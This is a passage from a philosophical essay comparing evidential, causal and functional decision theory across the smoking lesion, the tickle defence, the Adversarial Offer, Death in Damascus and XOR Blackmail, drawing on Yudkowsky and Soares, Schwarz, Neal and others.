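In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares turn an evidential agent's model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion merely by renaming the variables. The same renaming works for a causal agent. (Their own theory needs a different graph for each problem, and recommends smoking.)

Smoking is bad news about whether Susan has the gene, just as buying box 1 is bad news about what the box contains, but neither act changes what it is evidence about. If the causal structure alone made conditioning on the act right for the buyer, it would make it right for Susan too. Anyone who thinks the buyer should decline and Susan should smoke has to find some other difference between the two cases.

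Smoking is better than abstaining whether or not Susan carries the gene, but neither box is better than declining under every prediction the seller could have made. Dominance therefore requires Susan to smoke but doesn't require the buyer to buy. An evidentialist can't use this difference to distinguish the cases, because EDT rejects some dominant options, such as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The evidentialist has to look instead at what each agent knows.

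### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that Susan already has the bad news before she lights a cigarette. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, she can notice the wish, or "tickle", in herself. Here are 1,000 people who fit the earlier probabilities, divided by whether they crave cigarettes:

| | Carry the gene | Don't carry it | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
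| Crave cigarettes and smoke | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Crave cigarettes and abstain | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| No craving, but smoke | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| No craving, and abstain | 90 | 360 | 20% |

Once Susan knows that she craves cigarettes, her chance of carrying the gene is 80 percent and her chance of cancer is 40 percent, whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, smoking now has an expected value of −399 and abstaining has one of −400, so EDT recommends smoking.

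Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general argument. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, and A the act. If C can influence A only through those beliefs and desires, then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent who is certain of T can drop it from both sides. Her act is then independent of the common cause C, so it gives her no further evidence about C or its other effects. Philosophers say that T "screens off" the act from the cause.

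The tickle defence assumes that Susan acts on her beliefs and desires and knows what they are. Lewis objected that some agents don't meet these conditions, and that a decision theory should advise them too. Neal suspects that people who tell Susan to smoke are reasoning causally, and that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. He may be right about what persuades people, but EDT's advice to a self-aware Susan is still correct.

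### What the seller would have to read

Eells applied the same defence to Newcomb's problem, where it makes EDT recommend taking both boxes. Whether the defence also makes an EDT buyer accept the Adversarial Offer depends on how the seller predicts.

Suppose every customer feels drawn to one of the two boxes, and the seller can detect which one and predicts that he will choose it. Three in four customers do, so her accuracy is 0.75. But a customer who feels drawn to box 1 and knows her method can work out that box 2 holds $3. Under EDT, box 2 is worth $2 to him after subtracting its price, so he buys it and makes a profit. Her accuracy of 0.75 holds for her customers in general, but not for him once he knows what she detected.

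The buyer may know his own desires without knowing exactly what the predictor inferred from them. If those desires screen off his choice from the prediction, his credence in each possible prediction is the same whichever option he considers. EDT then uses the same weights as CDT, so the one-half bound applies and some box is worth at least 50 cents to him. If the tickle defence worked against every predictor, an EDT buyer would always buy a box too.

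Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer doesn't allow this, because the buyer himself believes that the prediction is right with probability 0.75. Neal's matching condition for Newcomb's problem covers even private knowledge, such as a first inclination towards one box. The seller must therefore rely on something the buyer can't observe in himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. If the seller knows that mechanism better than the buyer does, his choice of box 1 gives him evidence about her prediction, and under EDT he declines.

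An agent might also learn about herself while deliberating. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that suitable deliberation can break the correlation between act and state. In his model, the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing gradually become equal. An evidentialist who deliberates this way ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger grants that the correlation may survive if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does, as the seller does in the offer.

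Khan applied Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo, once deliberation has made it the same whether the traveller stays or flees. Staying is then worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10x, so they are equal when x is 0.45. If the probabilities conditional on staying and on fleeing approach each other at the same speed, their sum doesn't change. The traveller therefore ends up certain to stay if the sum is above 0.9 and certain to flee if it is below. Against a Death who predicts both choices equally well, the sum is 1, so she stays. A deliberating causalist ends up a little less than 50 percent likely to flee. Evidential and causal decision theory can therefore disagree even when deliberation has removed all the evidence that the choice gives about where Death is.

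### A gene that affects how people decide

Neal constructs a version of the smoking lesion problem to which the tickle defence doesn't apply. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is harmless, because a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews also find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. Yet people who choose to smoke get cancer more often. The remaining explanation is that the gene that causes cancer also affects which decision rule people use, for example by inclining its carriers towards CDT.

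Everyone now shares Susan's wish to smoke, so her choice is the only evidence of whether she has the gene. With the probabilities in the first table, EDT again assigns −369 to smoking and −130 to abstaining, so she abstains.

Eells denied that such a gene could affect rational people, arguing that a common cause doesn't influence which decision rule a rational agent uses. Neal replies that this requires rational people never to be mistaken about decision theory, and that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can stay mistaken for a long time. Ahmed thought the idea of such a gene absurd because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal's story avoids this objection because everyone in it knows the facts.

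Neal thinks that Susan should smoke in this case too. He imagines someone who notices that people he considers rational get cancer more often than people he considers irrational. It would be strange for that person to try to avoid cancer by doing something he thought irrational. But an evidentialist doesn't think that abstaining is irrational, so the comparison won't persuade her. She can also explain why she would smoke only in the original case, since only there did a craving give her the evidence before she chose.

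Her explanation is consistent, but she has to accept an unattractive result. Susan's choice is evidence about a part of herself that she can't observe, just as the buyer's purchase is in the Adversarial Offer. If that evidence gives the buyer a reason to decline, it also gives Susan a reason to abstain from smoking, even though abstaining won't protect her.

### Paying for better news

EDT can also cost an agent money. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner, John, whose captors toss a fair coin. They will torture him if it lands tails and free him if it lands heads. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90 percent probability after tails and 10 percent after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory of each round after it ends, so he doesn't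 know which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he is someone who pays every time, so he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself. For people who pay, the average chance of red across the two rounds is 94.5 percent after tails and 14.5 percent after heads. Red is therefore weaker evidence of tails for them, and his credence in torture is

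0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) = 0.867

EDT counts this as an improvement worth far more than a dollar, so John pays.

The captors torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't, so paying doesn't make torture less likely. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because the evidence comes from what John does when he sees red, regardless of the desires behind it. Isaacs and Levinstein add that comparing who ends up richer now counts against EDT. They concede that a ratifiability test would plausibly change the verdict, but they set it aside because such tests sometimes rule out every option. They also accept that the case depends on memory loss, though they can replace it with a twin who is sure to make the same choice.

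John pays and gets nothing he wants, as an outsider could tell him beforehand. Critics say much the same about the CDT agent's purchase in the Adversarial Offer. John's captors can profit from EDT agents just as the seller in that case can profit from CDT agents, though the captors need a stranger arrangement.

### Personal decision theory

Sjölander tries to settle such disputes with a common measure of performance. In his structural equations for the smoking lesion, the gene influences smoking and cancer, and smoking and cancer determine utility. Background terms capture everything else that makes people differ, so an "agent" is one complete setting of those terms. He adds two variables to each agent: the decision theory she follows and her subjective, possibly wrong, model of the equations.

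In his definitions, EDT maximises the average utility of the people who actually perform an act, according to the agent's model. CDT maximises the average that would result if the whole population performed it. He thinks it makes more sense for an agent to care about her own result than about an average. Under his "personal decision theory" (PDT), she therefore maximises the utility she herself would get from the act.

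As in Newcomb's problem, he judges a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker had everybody follow it. He proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory if agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. Under the same conditions, CDT does at least as well as EDT.

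In his version of the lesion problem, smoking can harm some people. Suppose 60 percent of people would be better off smoking and 40 percent better off abstaining, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.6, whereas under PDT each person makes the choice that suits her and the average is 1. In Susan's world smoking harms nobody, so she should smoke under both theories.

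Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the second condition, because the predictor may detect which theory a player follows and fill the box accordingly. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply. PDT takes both boxes, so it does better than EDT only when CDT does.

The first condition is also very demanding. As Sjölander notes, an agent with a correct model of what each act would bring her has no uncertainty left. PDT's optimality therefore means that someone who knows the result of every option can't do better than choose the best one. A buyer with such a model would know which box was full, so he would never buy an empty one. An ordinary buyer who followed PDT would have to estimate what each box would pay him. Since his purchase doesn't affect the prediction, he would evaluate both boxes with the same credences about it, and he would buy because of the one-half bound.

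The comparison between CDT and EDT doesn't answer Eells's tickle defence either. Sjölander's EDT agent considers the average for everyone who smokes, whereas Susan in the tickle defence considers only people who share her craving.

### An observer's statistics and the agent's own case

Neal separates the probabilities of an outside observer, who relies on past frequencies, from those of the person choosing. An insurer who knows only that Susan smokes should put her risk of cancer at 37 percent. Susan also knows that she craves cigarettes, so she should put it at 40 percent, even if she abstains. Both are reasoning correctly, but she has more information.

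She may also know how she makes decisions. In Sjölander's basic model, the gene doesn't affect people's theories or beliefs, so it can influence smoking only among people who follow neither CDT nor EDT. A committed follower of either theory then has reason to doubt that the correlation applies to her. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no such reason, because the 0.75 is his own credence about his choice.

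Even when the statistics apply to an agent, they may not show what she would gain by acting differently. Non-smokers are healthier than smokers because fewer of them carry the gene. If all 500 smokers in the example had abstained, 185 of them would still have got cancer, and all 500 would have lost the pleasure of smoking.

By contrast, if 1,000 people each bought a box, they would lose about $250 in total. Declining pays zero whatever the seller predicted, so differences between people who buy and people who decline don't distort the comparison. A critic of CDT can therefore argue that the buyers would have saved money by declining, without relying on EDT's formula.

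A causal decision theorist can reply, as in the guessing game, that the buyers passed up an even better option. If they had all taken the other box, they would have made at least $1,250 in total, because that box was full in about 750 cases. The critic can again doubt that the buyers could have found this option.

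## A predictor that runs a copy of the player

Conditioning on the act leads the buyer to decline the Adversarial Offer, but it also leads Susan to give up smoking, which in her case is a harmless pleasure. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends that the buyer decline and that Susan smoke, because the correlation arises differently in the two cases. A seller who works out what the buyer will decide is modelling the buyer's reasoning, which a gene does not do.

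### Choosing the output of a procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and aims and outputs an act. They compare a good predictor and the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator influences the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on that sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, since changing the colour of one would not have changed the colour of the other.

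An agent who follows FDT intervenes, as a CDT agent does, but on the output of the procedure instead of the act.

```
   CDT: intervene on the act        FDT: intervene on the output

        procedure                          output <-- fixed from
        /                                  /    \         outside
       v                                  v      v
  prediction     act <-- fixed       prediction   act
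        \       /        from              \     /
         v     v         outside            v   v
          payoff                            payoff
```

For an act A and states S, the value of A under FDT is

W(A) = sum over S of P(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × u(A, S)

Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts the buyer's choice by running an imperfect copy of his procedure, which gives her an accuracy of 0.75. When the buyer supposes that his procedure outputs "box 1", he also supposes that her copy did so with probability 0.75. Each box therefore has an expected value of −$0.25 to him after subtracting its price, the same as under EDT, so he declines.

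The one-half bound doesn't apply here, because its proof uses the same credences about the prediction for both boxes. When he considers buying a box, it has a 25 percent chance of being full, so the chances for the two boxes add up to only one half.

Declining is also stable for an FDT buyer. If he is sure that he will decline, he agrees that both boxes are probably full. But when he considers buying box 1, he imagines that his procedure had that output all along, in which case the seller probably left the box empty. He therefore has no reason to change his mind, or to pay on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale.

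### Death's coin and Susan's gene

Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death is again right 90 percent of the time, but now because he runs a copy of the traveller's procedure. A traveller who follows FDT then assigns each city and the merchant's coin the same value as one who follows EDT, and so pays for the toss that a follower of CDT rejects.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an infallible Death and a charge of $1,000 for fleeing to Aleppo. An FDT agent stays, since she will die in either city and staying saves the $1,000. A deliberational CDT agent who values survival at $1,000,000 settles on a credence of 50.05 percent that she will stay. If she then chooses at those odds, she pays to flee almost half the time and dies anyway.

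Soares and Levinstein add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Surviving in a city is worth 1,000 and dying there is worth 0. Dying on the mountain is worth 500, because the traveller gets to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −1, because of the climb. Either city is better than the mountain wherever Death is waiting, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But an infallible Death meets the traveller wherever she goes, so an FDT agent climbs and gets 500, while a CDT agent gets 0. Soares and Levinstein think this is a more general counterexample to CDT than the coin. It may not persuade a committed two-boxer, though, because climbing is dominated, just as one-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. Declining the seller's boxes isn't dominated, so the sale is a better test for someone who trusts dominance.

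For Susan, FDT gives the same answer as CDT. Her chance of cancer doesn't depend on what her procedure outputs, so smoking is better by the pleasure it brings. But if the gene affects whether she smokes, and her procedure determines what she does, the gene must affect which procedure she has. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible procedures, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who don't, and assume that she can't tell which is hers. Smoking is then better by its value to her multiplied by her credence that the procedure she is considering is the one that determines what she does.

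They admit that this is contrived, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the statistics that deter an EDT agent would be false. They prefer a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

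Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her, since she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. But paying doesn't prevent termites. If one house in ten has them, homeowners who would pay have them just as often as those who would refuse, and lose another $900 on average. An FDT agent refuses because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

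### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares trace CDT's failures to "impossible interventions". Suppose a CDT agent takes both boxes from an infallible predictor and leaves with $1,000. If we ask him what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, because the second box was empty. His answer describes a situation in which the infallible predictor was wrong. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

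This diagnosis fits an infallible predictor better than it fits the seller. She is wrong one time in four, so a buyer who imagines finding $3 in his box is imagining something possible. The objection to his reasoning has to be that he gives the box at least an even chance of being full, when only a quarter of the boxes people buy are full.

Schwarz rejects the diagnosis in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post based on his referee's report on the paper. He writes that when a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she imagines that her decision procedure outputs one-boxing, not that it outputs two-boxing while she takes one box. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce don't require anyone to consider impossible situations.

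Schwarz is right about the agent's own procedure. But if the predictor ran an exact copy of it, the agent would have to imagine that one function gave two different outputs for the same input. A defender of CDT could answer that the copy might have malfunctioned. That is possible, but the agent would have to imagine a malfunction whenever she considered acting differently from the copy.

### Supposing that a fixed procedure had a different output

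FDT has a similar problem. A function's outputs are logically necessary, so if the buyer's procedure outputs "decline", supposing that it outputs "box 1" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

Schwarz thinks the gap may be fatal. Mathematicians do reason from false assumptions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the buyer reasons this way from "my procedure outputs box 1", he can conclude both that the seller left box 1 empty and that she filled it. The supposition may also make his credences incoherent, since he would be certain of the basic facts of arithmetic and of something they refute.

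Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to judge how the prediction would vary with their choice. An FDT agent only has to answer questions of that narrow kind.

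The comparison with unproved conjectures works well while the buyer is still deliberating, because he doesn't yet know what his procedure will output and can treat each output as possible. It works less well once he can foresee the output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem is almost certain she will take one box, and she must still be able to say what would follow if her procedure's output were to take both.

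Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The buyer could suppose that he is the kind of person who buys box 1, which is possible, since such people exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines having a different decision procedure. She would then also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her had predicted the new procedure, and she would need a rule for working out what else would change. Schwarz's version avoids the contradiction but still needs such a rule.

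He adds that such a theory would have to settle whether the buyer, when he supposes that his procedure has a different output for this sale, should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If they aren't held fixed, FDT could recommend an act in this sale because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

### Learning which predictions follow the act

FDT needs a graph showing what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given, and say that working it out from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Armstrong's *ACDT* is a partial answer. The ACDT agent learns from repeated play whether to draw an arrow from its decision to the prediction. It doesn't have to imagine that a function had a different output, or know how the predictor works. Armstrong leaves open whether the arrow stands for influence on the past or for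 a predictor's model of the agent.

ACDT drops CDT's assumption that a decision can be linked only to events it physically causes, but keeps the rest of the theory. An ACDT agent that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself learns that the two always make the same choice, and it cooperates.

An ACDT agent, however, learns nothing from a single sale. It has to discover that what happens to similar agents is evidence about itself, whereas FDT assumes from the start that equivalent procedures in equivalent situations have the same output. Until the ACDT agent discovers this, it could watch a thousand other customers buy empty boxes and still buy one. Armstrong suggests giving the agent a prior that favours the arrow whenever the evidence would convince us that a predictor is accurate. This would speed up learning, but the designer would then be making the judgement that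 the agent was supposed to learn to make.

XOR Blackmail shows how the agent could learn the wrong causal arrow. Whenever it receives a letter, the house is sound if it pays and has termites if it refuses. An agent that looked only at those occasions would conclude that paying prevents termites. It must also count the times when no letter came to find out that the rate of termites is the same whether it pays or refuses. Armstrong expects it to work this out eventually and refuse to pay, though it may need more evidence than a CDT agent, which refuses immediately.

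### What counts as a copy

A seller rarely has an exact copy of her customer. Soares and Levinstein say that a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent should still vary with the agent's output, but they admit that FDT needs a theory of similarity between procedures, which nobody has yet supplied.

The gap can change FDT's advice. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same guess about everyone, based on what most people in a sample chose. Suppose, similarly, that three quarters of a town would buy the same box, and the seller leaves that box empty for everybody. No buyer knows which box it is. A buyer who considers himself typical thinks any box he buys has a 75 percent chance of being empty, so EDT recommends declining.

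Under FDT, he has to decide whose choices would change along with the output of his procedure. If only his own would change, each box has an even chance of being full, and buying one gains him 50 cents on average. If more than half the town counts as running his procedure, any box he buys is certain to be empty, and he loses $1. Whether FDT recommends buying or declining therefore depends on how similar his neighbours must be to him to count as running the same procedure.

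Soares and Levinstein discuss a related difficulty in James Joyce's Murder Lesion case. A marksman could improve life in his country by shooting a despot. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot and always hit. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the average outcome of shooting is about −16.7.

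The lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so Soares and Levinstein assume that it sometimes makes people shoot or hold back regardless of what FDT recommends. The recommendation matters only to people who are free to follow it, and in their model one in five of those people has the lesion, as in the population as a whole. For them, shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

so FDT recommends it. Soares and Levinstein grant that people who shoot may do worse on average, but they blame factors that no decision theory can control. Lewis said much the same about two-boxers. An FDT buyer could likewise disregard a seller whose whole record came from customers who buy out of habit, whatever they have reasoned. His defence against her depends on her having modelled his reasoning.

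### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives "insane" advice in some cases. In one, a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer asks for $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and seldom approaches anyone else. He will never be in this position again. FDT recommends refusing, because someone whose decision procedure leads him to refuse would rarely be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

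FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. In one version by Yudkowsky and Soares, she demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. If she mistakenly approaches nine in every 10,000 people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, while people who pay always lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the error rate is above one in 1,000, the agent pays. With a demand of $1 and the same threatened loss, the threshold is one in a million. Schwarz's blackmailer would have to be that accurate for FDT to recommend refusing, but if she were, FDT would indeed recommend accepting ruin rather than paying $1.

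Yudkowsky and Soares defend such advice mainly by arguing that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one measures. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better, but FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. One reader of his post argued that an infallible blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent, so the case in which FDT does badly couldn't arise. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He prefers to judge theories by how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this was the right test.

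Schwarz also gives an example in which FDT agents seem worse off by either measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. CDT agents in his position stay childless and are happier. The reader replied that the chain of ancestors facing this choice can't go back forever, since an ancestor whose own existence didn't depend on what FDT recommends would have had no such reason to have children. This objection is a problem for the example if every ancestor followed FDT infallibly, but Schwarz needs only a fair chance that the father did.

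Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They haven't found a way to define fairness precisely. Schwarz thinks the claim is true only if "depends" is read in a special way that is tailored to FDT. On a causal reading, even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

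These objections are weaker against FDT's advice in the Adversarial Offer. The buyer can't see inside the boxes, so declining never means giving up a sum he knows is there. Schwarz finds it intuitive that a predictable buyer should buy nothing. Schwarz can therefore agree with FDT about the sale but not about blackmail, though he needs a reason other than FDT for declining to buy.

He himself proposes that agents who have to deal with blackmailers change what they want. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay. Similarly, a CDT buyer could decline this kind of sale if he hated it enough to outweigh what he expects to gain. A seller with an accuracy of 0.75 can profitably raise the prize to almost $4, and the buyer may then expect to gain nearly $1 from a box after paying for it. A more accurate seller could offer a larger prize.

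### The player who may be the copy

Neal argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box, without supposing anything impossible, if the predictor runs a copy of the player. He thinks that near-perfect prediction (99.99% accuracy, for example) would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts and surroundings, since someone's choice might depend on whether a pencil breaks. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real player. A player who knows how the prediction works should therefore be 50% confident that she is the copy.

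If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This sum doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on her credence about the other player's choice, so one-boxing is stable. Under EDT, the advantage is almost $999,000 when the accuracy is close to 1. Neal explains that the EDT calculation includes the effect of both players taking one box, while the CDT calculation includes only the effect of one of them doing so.

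The argument requires the copy to care about the real player's winnings. An indifferent copy would decide as if it were real, since its choice could matter to it only in that case, and under CDT it would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real player and is never sure she isn't that player. The argument also fails if the simulation isn't conscious, because the player then knows she is real. FDT needs neither assumption, since a procedure can have the same output in a conscious person and an unconscious machine.

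Neal limits his conclusion to human players. Copying a computer program is easy, but he thinks it is unclear whether running a conscious program twice would produce two minds or one, and whether the right decision for a program is the same as for a person.

### The copy at the sale

Neal doesn't apply his argument to the Adversarial Offer, but the same method gives an answer. Suppose the seller runs one copy of the buyer, which can buy either box or decline, and then puts $3 in each box the copy doesn't buy. The buyer has a credence of one half that they are the copy, and wants the real buyer to have as much money as possible.

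Suppose first that he is sure both he and his counterpart will decline. If he is real, the copy has declined and both boxes are full, so buying one would gain $2. If he is the copy, buying would make the seller leave that box empty, but the real buyer is going to decline anyway and would lose nothing. Buying is therefore worth

0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $0 = $1

Declining is worth nothing, so CDT tells him to buy. Here are the values for other expectations about his counterpart:

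| What he expects his counterpart to do | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $1 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $1 |
| Buy one of them, each equally likely | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Decline | $1 | $1 | $0 |

The one-half bound no longer forces him to buy. If he is sure that his counterpart will buy a box but has no idea which, CDT recommends declining, because if he is the copy, declining will fill both boxes for the real buyer. But if he then concludes that his counterpart will decline too, buying looks better again. Whichever choice in the table he expects his counterpart to make, CDT recommends a different one.

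Adding more copies doesn't make declining stable. If the seller ran nine copies and the buyer thought he was equally likely to be the original or any one of them, buying would still be worth 0.1 × $2 = 20 cents to him if he was sure that all ten would decline. Declining is also unstable if the seller runs a single copy and misreads its choice a quarter of the time. If her errors are split equally between the other two predictions, buying is worth about 81 cents to a buyer who expects both himself and the copy to decline.

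The causal argument works much better if the buyer and the copy can each roll their own die. If his counterpart is equally likely to buy box 1, buy box 2 or decline, all three options are worth about 67 cents to him, so he has no reason not to choose with the same odds. The real buyer then also earns 67 cents on average, the most that any policy can earn against a seller who runs one copy. An agent who reasoned only about causes could therefore do as well as an FDT agent who could randomise, and better than someone who always declined.

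In the original offer, however, the buyer can't randomise, so an exact copy does whatever he does. He therefore knows that the real buyer loses $1 if both buy and keeps his money if both decline. To decline for that reason, he would have to evaluate the two choices together, although neither causes the other. An EDT agent links them by conditioning on his own choice, and an FDT agent by treating both as the output of one procedure. Neal's argument gives a CDT agent no such link. The agent doesn't need one in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box has the same advantage whatever the other player does.

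A seller could instead predict choices from her customers' habits and be right 55 percent of the time. The buyer then knows that he is not a copy, and the one-half bound applies as before. With a prize of $2.10, CDT again recommends buying a box, and EDT recommends declining. FDT's recommendation depends on whether her statistics count as a model of his decision procedure.
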